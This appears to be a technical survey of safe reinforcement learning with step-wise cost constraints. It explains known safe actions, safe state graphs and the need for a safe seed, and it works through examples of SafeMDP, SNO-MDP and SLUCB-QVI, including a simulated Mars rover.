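# Known safe actions and safe state graphs in safe reinforcement learning, and learning without them

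## Safety at every step, and what the learner is told in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many repetitions it learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Because it learns by trying actions, a standard learner will sooner or later try harmful ones. These do little damage in a board game but can do a great deal in a power grid or a car. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that adds limits on cost, which means anything the designer wants little of, such as heat, speed near a wall or the dose of a drug.

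Many algorithms in this field come with a proof that, with high probability, the learner stays within the safety limit at every step from the start of training. These proofs assume that someone has given the learner certain knowledge in advance, such as a safe action for each state or a graph of safe moves between states. How useful the guarantee is depends on whether anyone can supply that knowledge, and on how much harm a learner does without it.

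### The decision process

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual model, the episodic Markov decision process. It has a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of states and a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions. The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each ($H$ is the horizon), and every episode begins in the same state $s_1$. When the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$, whatever happened earlier. The states with positive probability form the successor set of that action. Each choice also has an average reward $r_h(s,a)$ and an average cost $c_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only noisy readings of them. The learner knows the limit $\tau$ on cost but not $P$, $r$ or $c$.

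A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every state and step, and its value $V_1^{\pi}(s_1)$ is its average total reward per episode.

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a warehouse robot has two steps per episode and $\tau = 0.5$. It starts at the Dock, where it can wait, drive into the aisle or take the ramp.

| Step | State | Action | Cost | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
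| 1 | Dock | wait | 0.1 | 0.2 | Dock |
| 1 | Dock | aisle | 0.3 | 0.6 | Aisle |
| 1 | Dock | ramp | 0.2 | 1 | Platform (probability 0.95) or Ledge (0.05) |
| 2 | Dock, Aisle or Platform | any | 0 | 0 | end of episode |
| 2 | Ledge | either of two | 0.9 | 0 | end of episode |

Costs and rewards may differ from step to step, so the Dock can offer three choices at the start and only harmless idling afterwards. The second step gives no reward, so a policy's value depends only on its choice at the Dock. Waiting is worth 0.2, the aisle 0.6 and the ramp 1.

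Two sums measure how well a learner does. Regret is the reward that it loses, over all episodes, compared with the best safe policy:

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(V_1^{*}(s_1)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)\Big)$$

Here $\pi^k$ is the policy that the learner uses in episode $k$, and $V_1^{*}$ is the value of the best policy that keeps the limit. Cumulative violation adds up the amounts by which costs exceed the limit:

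$$\mathrm{Viol}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[c_h(s_h^k,a_h^k)-\tau\big]_+ ,\qquad [x]_+=\max\{x,0\}$$

The costs in this sum are averages, so one noisy reading above $\tau$ does not count as a violation. But the states and actions are the ones that actually occurred, so a robot that takes the ramp and lands on the Platform has violated nothing in that episode, even if it landed there by luck.

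Suppose the robot takes the ramp in 100 episodes in a row. It lands on the Ledge about 5 times and exceeds the limit by 0.4 each time, for a total violation of about 2. Its regret is $-40$, because the best safe choice (the aisle, as shown below) earns 0.4 less per episode than the ramp. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) explains that regret can be negative because a policy that breaks the constraint may earn more than any policy that respects it. We therefore have to check the violation as well before treating low regret as evidence of a good learner.

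### Why a cheap step must not pay for a costly one

The plus sign in the formula for violation makes steps below the cost limit count as zero, so they can't offset steps above it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives an example in which the cost is 1 below the limit in odd episodes and 1 above it in even ones. Over 100 episodes the differences add up to zero, so a measure that allows offsetting reports no violation, although the learner broke the limit half the time. With the plus sign, the violation is 50. The paper calls the measure that allows offsetting "soft" violation and the other "hard" violation.

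The same problem arises in the warehouse. If low-cost steps earned credit against later violations, each trip up the ramp would contribute $-0.3$ for the ramp and, on average, $-0.455$ for the second step. After 100 episodes the total would be about $-75$, and the robot could then fall off the Ledge every day for months before the total rose above zero.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* introduced the term "error cancellations" for this effect, in a setting where the limit applies to a whole episode and safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) remark that driving very carefully tomorrow does not undo driving into a wall today. They describe a learner that alternates between an unsafe policy with high reward and an overcautious policy with low reward. Both its regret and its violation can be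 zero under the offsetting measure, even though every second episode is unsafe.

This worry applies to the popular primal-dual methods, which penalize cost, raising the penalty when the learner breaks the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. These methods tend to oscillate around the best policy instead of settling on it. Müller and colleagues trace the cancellations to these oscillations, and in their simulations the unmodified methods kept accumulating violations once good episodes no longer cancelled bad ones.

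### Limits on total cost and limits at each step

Most of the literature does not limit cost at each step at all. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected seven common ways to write a safety constraint, of which three matter most here. Without discounting, and with $\xi$ for a limit on the total, they are:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h} c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le \xi \qquad \text{(expected total cost)}$$

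$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_h,a_h)\big]\le \tau \ \text{ for every } h \qquad \text{(expected cost at each step)}$$

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big[c(s_h,a_h)\le \tau\big]=1 \ \text{ for every } h \qquad \text{(cost at each step, with certainty)}$$

Limiting expected total cost is popular because it is convenient. Total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so a designer can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and use an ordinary learning algorithm to maximize the result.

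The ramp satisfies the first two formulas. Its expected total cost is $0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.245$, far below the total of 1 that two steps at the limit would allow, and its expected cost at the second step is 0.045, far below the limit of 0.5. Only the third formula rules the ramp out, because the second step costs 0.9 with probability 0.05. From here on, "step-wise constraint" means this strict version, which many papers call an "instantaneous hard constraint". Not all papers use the term this way. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also promises zero violation of "stepwise" constraints, but it limits the expected cost at a step, so the ramp would pass.

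A policy that meets a safety limit on average can exceed it in many individual episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a tiny process in which going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage and can be repeated, while going right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the second does no damage in one episode out of six, more than 5 in about a third, and 10 or more in roughly 16 per cent.

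Limits on the average still suit some problems. When there is a monthly energy budget, the owner cares about the average, and a strict limit at each step would reduce reward without any benefit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that a step-wise constraint is a special case of a limit on the expected total cost. Each step outside the safe states and actions has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and the expected total must be 0. Because the cost is never negative, the probability of any unsafe step must then be 0. For the same reason, no policy can keep *strictly* below the limit, so algorithms that need such a policy, including those of Li and colleagues, do not work with this formulation.

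### Working backwards from the last step

The ramp costs 0.2, well under the limit, at the moment when the robot takes it. All the harm is in where it may lead. To say which actions are safe one therefore has to look ahead, and the tidy way to do so is to start at the end of the episode and work backwards. Zuo and colleagues define the safe states $\mathcal{S}^{\mathrm{safe}}_h$ and the safe actions $\mathcal{A}^{\mathrm{safe}}_h(s)$ together. After the last step nothing more can go wrong, so $\mathcal{S}^{\mathrm{safe}}_{H+1}=\mathcal{S}$. Then, for $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$:

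$$\mathcal{A}^{\mathrm{safe}}_h(s)=\big\{a : c_h(s,a)\le\tau \ \text{ and every successor of } (s,a) \text{ lies in } \mathcal{S}^{\mathrm{safe}}_{h+1}\big\}$$

$$\mathcal{S}^{\mathrm{safe}}_h=\big\{s : \mathcal{A}^{\mathrm{safe}}_h(s)\neq\varnothing\big\}$$

In the warehouse this takes two rounds. At step 2, the Dock, the Aisle and the Platform all have harmless actions, so they are safe states. Both actions at the Ledge have a cost of 0.9, so it has no safe action and is not a safe state. At step 1, waiting and taking the aisle pass both tests. The ramp passes the test on its own cost but fails the test on successors because it can lead to the Ledge. This leaves the Dock with two safe actions out of three. The best safe policy takes the aisle and earns 0.4 less reward per episode than the best policy without the safety requirement.

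The Ledge is a dead-end state. Standing there may do no harm, but no action is certain to avoid an unsafe step. In a longer process, a state where every action might lead to the Ledge is also a dead end. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, find such states recursively when costs depend only on the state. They start with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly add every state where each action has some chance of leading into the set. They call the added states "potentially unsafe", and their example is a car that has to brake or turn early because braking will soon be too late to help. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes a similar distinction in control-theory terms, between a safe set of states that satisfy the constraints now and a feasible set from which a given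 policy will keep satisfying them.

The safe graph has an arrow from one state to another whenever a safe action makes that move with positive probability. A policy is safe exactly when every move it can make, starting from $s_1$, stays inside this graph. At least one safe policy exists as long as the recursion does not remove $s_1$, and Zuo and colleagues assume only this, as do Xiong and colleagues.

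Safety here depends only on whether a probability is zero. The ramp would be unsafe even if the chance of reaching the Ledge were one in a million. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) point out in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that no policy satisfies such a strict constraint if the learner can end up in an unsafe state from every state, so the common textbook assumption that every state is reachable from every other has to be dropped. Very little in a real warehouse has a probability of exactly zero, so whoever builds the model must decide which remote accidents to treat as impossible, and the guarantee does not cover those accidents.

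### A safe action for every state, or a safe graph

If the learner had $P$ and $c$, running the recursion before the first episode would be enough, but it has neither. Researchers usually make up for this with two assumptions, which Wei and colleagues specifically want to do without.

*A known safe action for every state.* *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that for each state $s$ the learner knows an action $a_0(s)$ whose cost is below $\tau$ at every step, and knows that cost too. Its safe action set contains every action with $c_h(s,a)\le\tau$, regardless of which states the action can lead to. The learner doesn't need to look ahead because the assumption rules out dead ends. Every state it reaches has a safe action, so the recursion never removes a state. The assumption also gives the learner a safe first move.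 In the warehouse the assumption is false, since no $a_0(\text{Ledge})$ exists, and a learner that relied on it would count the ramp as safe.

*A known safe graph.* Shi and colleagues allow unsafe states and assign a cost to each move from a state, through an action, to the next state. Their learner starts with a seed, a small safe graph in which every move stays within the cost limit. It also knows the cost of one move at each step. For the robot, "wait at the Dock, then idle" would be enough. The seed doesn't have to cover states it never leads to, so nobody has to find a safe action at the Ledge.

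The learner must also be told the successor set of every state and action, though not the probabilities. The robot would know in advance that the ramp can end on the Ledge, but not how often or at what cost. Shi and colleagues argue that their guarantee requires this knowledge. If the set for a good action wrongly includes an unsafe state, the learner will never take that action, and its regret will grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the set omits a real successor, the learner will eventually reach that state, which may be unsafe.

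Neither assumption is simply weaker than the other. Giving the learner a safe action for every state requires wide coverage and assumes that there are no dead ends. A safe graph can contain only a few states, but the learner must be told every state that can follow each of them.

Other papers assume different kinds of prior knowledge. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) gives the agent an initial set of safe state-action pairs among which it can move freely without getting stuck. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024), which studies a standard problem in control theory, assumes that the unknown dynamics lie within a known range of values and, in effect, that this range is narrow enough to identify at least one safe controller.

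### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

No learner, however clever, can guarantee that its first step is safe without being told something in advance about what is safe.

A robot must press one of two buttons, left or right, and has no information that distinguishes them. One has a cost of 0.1, which is within the limit, and the other has a cost of 0.9, which exceeds it. Because the robot has no data yet, it presses left with the same probability $p$ whichever button is unsafe. It therefore breaks the limit with probability $p$ if left is unsafe and $1-p$ if right is unsafe. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the chance of a violation is one half or more. More computing power or a better rule for choosing $p$ would not change the sum. With $m$ buttons of which only one is safe, the same reasoning gives a chance of at least $1-1/m$ in the worst case.

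Versions of this argument are common in the field. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses an extreme one called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action has unlimited reward, the other has unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which. Shi and colleagues say that without a seed the learner cannot avoid unsafe states and actions in the first episode. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes the practical point that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

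The existence of a safe choice does not help a learner that doesn't know which choice it is. Li and colleagues assume separately that some policy stays strictly within the limits and that the learner knows which policy it is. Waiting at the Dock is safe, but a robot that does not know this may still take the ramp on its first step.

The argument rules out a guarantee about the first step, but not a limit on the total number of mistakes. In the two-button world, a robot with a noiseless cost meter makes at most one mistake. Larger problems have many states to test, noisy readings and some rare successors (the robot meets the Ledge on one ramp trip in twenty), so the total can keep growing as the number of episodes rises. The argument also requires the buttons to be indistinguishable. A photograph of the wiring or a simulator would let the robot tell them apart, but these are also prior knowledge.

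A seed is also not enough by itself. If every action's cost were unrelated to all the others, the robot could wait at the Dock for a thousand episodes and learn nothing about the aisle. Liaw and Plaut note that their agent, likewise, gets no information about what acting would have brought when it abstains. To learn about an unknown action from a known safe one, the learner needs some link between them. Amani et al. and Shi et al. assume that costs are linear in known features, so the learner can use readings from one choice to estimate the costs of similar choices. Liaw and Plaut assume that similar inputs have similar rewards.

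### Two goals and two ways to treat doubt

That leaves a designer with two sensible goals. With a seed, the designer can ask that every policy $\pi^k$ be safe, with high probability, from the first episode to the last. Without one, the designer can reasonably ask that cumulative violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average per episode tends to zero. Li and colleagues give both kinds of result for limits on expected cost. They get zero violation when the learner knows a strictly safe policy, and a total violation that stays below a constant when it has to find one.

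For strict step-wise limits without a seed, the typical bound on total violation over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{K}$. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 multiplies the permitted total by ten, while the average per episode falls to a tenth. Such a bound does not guarantee that violations ever stop, nor does it limit the size of any single violation.

The two goals require the learner to treat uncertainty in opposite ways. After $n$ trials of an action, the learner has an average measured cost and a margin of error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding the margin to the average gives an upper confidence bound on the true cost, and subtracting it gives a lower one. Suppose the robot has tried the aisle a few times and has an average of 0.3 and a margin of 0.25, so the true cost lies between 0.05 and 0.55 with high probability. A pessimistic learner uses the upper bound and refuses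 to enter, because 0.55 is above the limit. An optimistic learner uses the lower bound and enters. With four times as much data and the same average, the margin halves, the interval narrows to between 0.175 and 0.425, and both learners make the same choice.

Before it has any data, a learner that is pessimistic about safety excludes every action except those the seed provides, so without a seed it could not act at all. Its set of permitted actions then grows, and with high probability always stays inside the true safe set, as in the construction of Amani and colleagues. A learner that is optimistic about safety starts by permitting every action and removes those that the data show to be unsafe, so its set shrinks towards the true safe set. Zuo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their set never loses a truly safe action. Both kinds of learner are usually optimistic about reward,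 which drives them to try new things.

Wei and colleagues argue that learners without a seed should be optimistic about cost, because trying doubtful actions early makes most later episodes safe and efficient. Liaw and Plaut object that this relies on later gains making up for early mistakes, and no amount of careful driving makes up for a fatal crash. The choice therefore depends largely on what a violation is. If 0.9 at the Ledge means a motor that runs hot for a minute, a few early visits are an acceptable way to learn where the Ledge is. If it means a destroyed robot, the designer needs a seed, and where nobody can supply one, no algorithm can guarantee more safety than the two-button example allows.

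## SafeMDP, with a known map and a safe starting area

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm for a robot that has to explore unfamiliar ground without a single unsafe move. The robot knows the map $f$ of its movements in advance, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the state $f(s,a)$. It also starts with a set $S_0$ of states it knows are safe, but does not know which other states are safe.

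The warehouse ramp, with its random outcome, does not fit this model, though it would fit that of Shi and colleagues.

Each state $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$ that must never fall below a threshold $\theta$. Unlike with a cost, higher values are better. The robot can take a noisy reading of $g$ in its current state. It earns no reward and is never reset to the start. Its only goal is to find as much of the safe region as possible.

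### Estimating safety in places the robot has not seen

Turchetta and colleagues link readings from safe states to states the robot has not visited by making two assumptions about how smoothly $g$ varies.

The first assumption lets the robot model $g$ with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. The designer chooses a kernel $k(s,s')$, a formula for how closely the values at two states go together, and it usually falls with distance. After $t$ readings, collected in a list $y_t$, standard formulas give an estimate $\mu_t(s)$ for every state and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(s)$ for its error:

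$$\mu_t(s)=k_t(s)^{\top}(K_t+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(s)=k(s,s)-k_t(s)^{\top}(K_t+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_t(s)$$

Here $k_t(s)$ lists the kernel values between $s$ and the measured states, $K_t$ contains the kernel values between pairs of measured states, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, and the error is smallest close to where the robot has measured. In the Mars experiment described below, the unknown quantity is the height of the ground, with a standard deviation of 10 metres before any reading. With the kernel used there, a single reading reduces this to about 0.9 metres at a distance of one metre, but only to about 8.5 metres at a distance of 14.5 metres.

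The robot uses these numbers to compute a confidence interval, $\mu_{t-1}(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)$, where $\beta_t$ sets how cautious the robot is. It keeps only the values that lie in every interval so far, so the lower bound $l_t(s)$ never falls and the upper bound $u_t(s)$ never rises.

The second assumption is a Lipschitz bound, a limit $L$ on how fast safety can change with the distance $d$ between states:

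$$|g(s)-g(s')|\le L\,d(s,s')$$

Suppose a cell on a grid has a safety value of at least 5, the threshold is 1, and safety drops by at most 2 per cell. The value is at least $5-2=3$ one cell away and at least $5-4=1$ two cells away, which just meets the threshold. Three cells away it could be as low as $-1$. The robot can therefore certify every cell up to two steps away as safe without visiting them.

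### Certifying, reaching and returning

In each round, SafeMDP first collects all states that pass this test:

$$S_t=\big\{s : l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge\theta \ \text{ for some } s'\in\hat S_{t-1}\big\}$$

The set $\hat S_{t-1}$ contains the states that the robot was allowed to visit in the previous round. Passing the test does not yet give permission to visit. A certified state may lie behind unsafe ones, or it may be a pit with no safe way out. The robot may therefore enter a state only if it also meets two conditions about movement:

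$$\hat S_t=S_t\,\cap\,R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\,\cap\,\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})$$

Reachability, $R^{\text{reach}}$, means that the state is in $\hat S_{t-1}$ or can be reached from it in one action. Returnability, $\bar R^{\text{ret}}$, means that a path of any length leads from the state back to $\hat S_{t-1}$ through certified states only. The robot can check both conditions before it moves because it has the map.

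In the published reviews from NeurIPS (2016), one referee asked why the robot has to be able to return if it is always in a safe state anyway. Returnability is stricter than the backward recursion for the warehouse, which only requires that the robot can carry on safely. For example, the recursion would allow a one-way chute into a fenced yard where the robot could drive around unharmed forever. SafeMDP rules it out because a robot in the yard could never explore anything else. Requiring returnability also keeps the robot out of dead-end states.

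Before SafeMDP, Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) restricted the agent to policies that let it recover from any state it visits. According to Turchetta and colleagues, that method has to solve a large linear program at every step, which is slow even for small problems. SafeMDP needs less computation because it treats safety and movement separately.

### Choosing where to measure

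The robot could now take readings anywhere in $\hat S_t$, but most of them would not enlarge the safe set. SafeMDP therefore considers only "expanders", states where a reading as high as the upper bound $u_t(s)$ would certify at least one new state. It picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, and the robot drives there by the shortest safe path and takes a reading. Then the next round starts. SafeMDP stops when no expanders remain, or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$.

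A corridor of six cells shows the whole cycle. The threshold is again 1 and $L$ is 2 per cell. The robot can move both ways, and for simplicity its readings have no noise.

| Cell | True safety value | How the robot certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | seed |
| 1 | 4 | from cell 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | from cell 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | from cell 2 |
| 4 | 2 | never |
| 5 | 4 | never |

At first the robot knows only that cell 0 has a value of at least 1, which certifies no neighbour. A reading at cell 0 raises this lower bound to 5, which certifies cells 1 and 2. The robot can enter cell 1 now, but cell 2 is two moves away and must wait until the next round. Suppose the Gaussian process puts the value of cell 1 between 2 and 6. If it were 6, cell 3 would have a value of at least $6-4=2$, so cell 1 is an expander and worth visiting. The reading there is 4, too low to certify cell 3. At cell 2 the robot reads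 3.2, which certifies cell 3 because $3.2-2=1.2$ is high enough. At cell 3 it reads 1.5, which gives cell 4 a lower bound of only $-0.5$. This is too low to certify cell 4, so exploration ends.

Cells 4 and 5 are safe, and so is every cell on the way to them. But the robot will never go there, because cell 3's safety value is too close to the threshold for the Lipschitz bound to guarantee that the cells beyond it are safe.

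### What "complete" exploration means

The theorem for SafeMDP makes two promises, which hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The robot never enters a state with $g(s)<\theta$, and after a finite number of readings the set $\hat S_t$ satisfies

$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)\subseteq\hat S_t\subseteq\bar R_0(S_0)$$

The outer set $\bar R_0(S_0)$ contains every state that the robot would find by repeating the steps above if it knew $g$ exactly at every state it had visited. The inner set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ is defined the same way, except that the robot subtracts a tolerance $\epsilon$ from each value before applying the Lipschitz bound. Exploration is complete if the set the robot ends with lies between these two. In the corridor, the outer set is cells 0 to 3. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the lower bound at cell 3 based on cell 2 is only $3.2-0.3-2=0.9$, so the inner set is cells 0 to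 2. Under the theorem, exploration therefore counts as complete whether or not the robot's final set includes cell 3.

"Complete" is thus relative to the seed. The robot will never enter a safe state if unsafe states surround it, if no safe path leads back from it, or if the only route to it crosses a stretch where the margin is too small. A different seed, say cell 5, would let the robot explore a different part of the corridor. Turchetta and colleagues describe $\bar R_0(S_0)$ as the largest set that any algorithm could certify without visiting unsafe states. That holds for algorithms that extend their knowledge only through the Lipschitz bound, but a learner that knew more about the shape of $g$ could sometimes certify states beyond such a stretch.

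The seed must be connected, meaning that the robot can travel between any two of its states without leaving the seed. A single state is enough if it has an action that leads back to it.

The number of readings grows at least fourfold when the designer halves $\epsilon$, and it counts readings only, not the moves between them. The safety promise is also expensive. The theorem sets

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$$

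where $B$ bounds the roughness of $g$ and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings can give. For $\delta=0.05$, $t=100$ and $\gamma_t=1$, each interval extends more than 360 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A robot that followed this rule would certify new ground very slowly, and the promise would still lapse if the designer had misjudged $L$ or the kernel.

### The Mars experiment

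A Mars rover suits SafeMDP's assumptions well. Signals from Earth take so long that NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover can travel 20 metres before new instructions arrive. It also cannot climb slopes steeper than 30 degrees. Turchetta and colleagues simulated such a rover on real terrain data from an orbiting camera. They divided a 120 by 70 metre area into one-metre squares, and the rover could move between them in four directions.

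The danger came from moving between squares, so the paper defined the safety of each move as the height of the current square minus the height of the next. Because the algorithm certifies states, the paper added an extra state for every action. The safety threshold was a slope of 25 degrees, which ruled out climbing more than about 47 centimetres in one move but always allowed driving downhill. The rover's map treated Mars as flat and every square as accessible, and all the uncertainty about the terrain was in the safety value.

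The rover started on fairly level ground, with a hill in one corner that it could not climb and a crater in another that it could enter but not leave. Turchetta and colleagues ran SafeMDP and four simpler methods for 525 rounds each, or until the first unsafe action:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe action |
| SafeMDP without expanders | no unsafe action, but explored only a small part of the area |
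| Safety threshold without returnability | soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Most uncertain move anywhere, with no safety threshold | crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The comparison shows that each part of SafeMDP contributes something, but it is weaker as a test of the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which in their formula puts the confidence bounds about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean instead of hundreds. Under the Gaussian process model, a move whose lower bound sits exactly on the threshold then has about an 8 per cent chance of being too steep. They also certified moves directly from the confidence intervals and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. They report having to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and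 useful exploration on a grid this coarse.

One NeurIPS referee asked how the designer of a real mission would obtain the settings when the heights are unknown, and how sensitive safety is to a poor choice. Two referees complained that the paper did not test SafeMDP against Moldovan and Abbeel's method, although it used a similar set-up. The experiment shows only that, with well-chosen settings, a rover on one piece of terrain explored most of what it could safely reach, with far less caution than the proof requires.

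### Learning safety first and reward second

SafeMDP maps safe ground but doesn't seek reward, so a rover using it would collect rock samples only by accident. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, added an unknown reward to the problem and kept the known deterministic map, the safe seed and the smoothness assumptions. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region much as SafeMDP does. It then fixes the region and looks for reward inside it, treating each state as if its reward were as high as the data allow. This second stage is simple because the robot doesn't have to check for safety while it stays inside the region.

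Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the robot stays safe throughout and acts almost optimally in all but a limited number of steps. "Optimally" here means relative to the best policy within the region that the robot can certify as safe from its seed. If the richest rocks lie outside that region, in cell 5 of the corridor, the robot can miss them and still count as almost optimal.

Finishing the first stage before starting the second can waste a lot of time, since the robot may study the safety of places with no useful reward. Wachi and Sui added a test for stopping early. The robot plans as if every doubtful state were safe and gave its highest plausible reward, and every certified state gave its lowest. If the best plan under these assumptions still stays within certified states, exploring safety further cannot increase the reward. For example, the robot can stop if certified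 cells give a reward of at least 0.6 per step and no doubtful cell could give more than 0.5. A second version also weights each doubtful state by the probability that it will turn out safe. This version loses the proof about reward but keeps the robot just as safe.

They tested the methods on a Mars grid of 40 by 30 cells with an invented, smoothly varying reward. The scores below are fractions of what a rover would earn if it knew all rewards and safety values from the start. SafeExpOpt-MDP is an earlier algorithm that pursues safety and reward together but, as Wachi and Sui note, has no guarantee about reward.

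| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, early stopping weighted by probability | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

Without early stopping, SNO-MDP earned less reward than the older algorithm, despite its theoretical advantage. The proof covers behaviour after exploration ends, but the score also reflects the reward the rover missed while exploring. No method failed, so the failure counts are little help in judging which is safest. The confidence intervals were again much narrower than the theorem requires.

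### Newer work on the seed and the map

SafeMDP grew out of safe Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best settings of a machine, such as a drone's controller, without trying a dangerous one. The search can try any setting next, so there is no map, but it still needs a seed, at least one setting already known to be safe. Two recent papers, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), work on the confidence bounds and still assume a seed. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) also needs one, but changes the smoothness assumption by basing the safety check on a Lipschitz bound instead of the Gaussian process. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on tuning mobile networks, warns that a cautiously configured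 search with a poor seed may never leave the region where it began.

Researchers have made more progress in doing without a known map. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) replaces the known dynamics with a Gaussian process model. It samples a finite number of possible dynamics from the model and simulates each one, and the resulting set of paths contains the true path with high probability. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) presents a method for safely exploring unknown environments on the way to a goal when transitions are random. The two-button argument still applies to both methods.

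*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) tries to explore beyond the safe region connected to the seed. It judges safety by an optimistic bound, so it can jump between separate safe regions. In the corridor, such a search could try cell 5 without first proving that cell 4 is safe. However, its guarantee is weaker, because it covers each step separately and holds only with a probability $\alpha$ that the designer chooses. The bound lies above the best estimate only when $\alpha$ is below one half, so an optimistic search has a guaranteed probability of safety below one half at each step.

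## SLUCB-QVI, with one known safe action in every state

Amani and colleagues designed SLUCB-QVI (Safe Linear Upper Confidence Bound Q/V Iteration) to maximize reward safely when transitions are random and unknown. Unlike SafeMDP, it doesn't need to know exactly where each action leads, but it must be given one safe action for every state it might visit.

### Safe linear bandits

The method developed from a simpler problem, the linear bandit. In a bandit problem, the learner picks an action and receives a reward in each round, and the state doesn't change. In a linear bandit, the average reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, whose weights the learner doesn't know. A safe linear bandit adds a safety limit that also depends on unknown weights.

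*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) introduced a two-phase algorithm. The learner first picks at random from a small set of actions known to be safe, until it has a good approximation of the whole safe set. It then looks for reward while gradually enlarging the set of actions it permits itself. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) had the learner combine a known safe action with exploratory ones. They define safety as a minimum on expected reward instead of a limit on cost, and expected regret after $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) points out that the best action may at first lie outside the set the learner has certified as safe, so caution can itself add to regret.

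In a decision process, the value of an action depends on which actions the learner will have certified as safe in the next state. This makes the problem harder than in a bandit, where a bad choice has no effect on later rounds. The dependence also caused an error, discovered later, in the analysis of SLUCB-QVI.

### What the learner knows

The learner knows a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, for every state and action. SLUCB-QVI assumes a linear MDP, in which costs, rewards and transition probabilities are all linear in these features. For costs this means

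$$c_h(s,a)=\langle \phi(s,a),\gamma_h\rangle$$

where $\gamma_h$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights, the same in every state, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum.

SLUCB-QVI starts with one safe action $a_0(s)$ in each state, whose cost $\tau_h(s)$ is known. Amani and colleagues suggest that a company could use the action its current strategy recommends, or one with little reward and a cost far below the limit.

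If the learner doesn't know the safe action's cost, it can still learn, but it has to play that action repeatedly to estimate the safety margin $\tau-\tau_h(s)$. This takes between $16\log K/(\tau-\tau_h(s))^2$ and $64\log K/(\tau-\tau_h(s))^2$ plays for each state and step. With $K=10{,}000$ episodes and a margin of 0.3, that is about 1,600 to 6,500 plays. In a large state space, the learner may never see the same state twice, so in practice someone has to supply the cost along with the safe action.

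### Estimating costs and certifying actions

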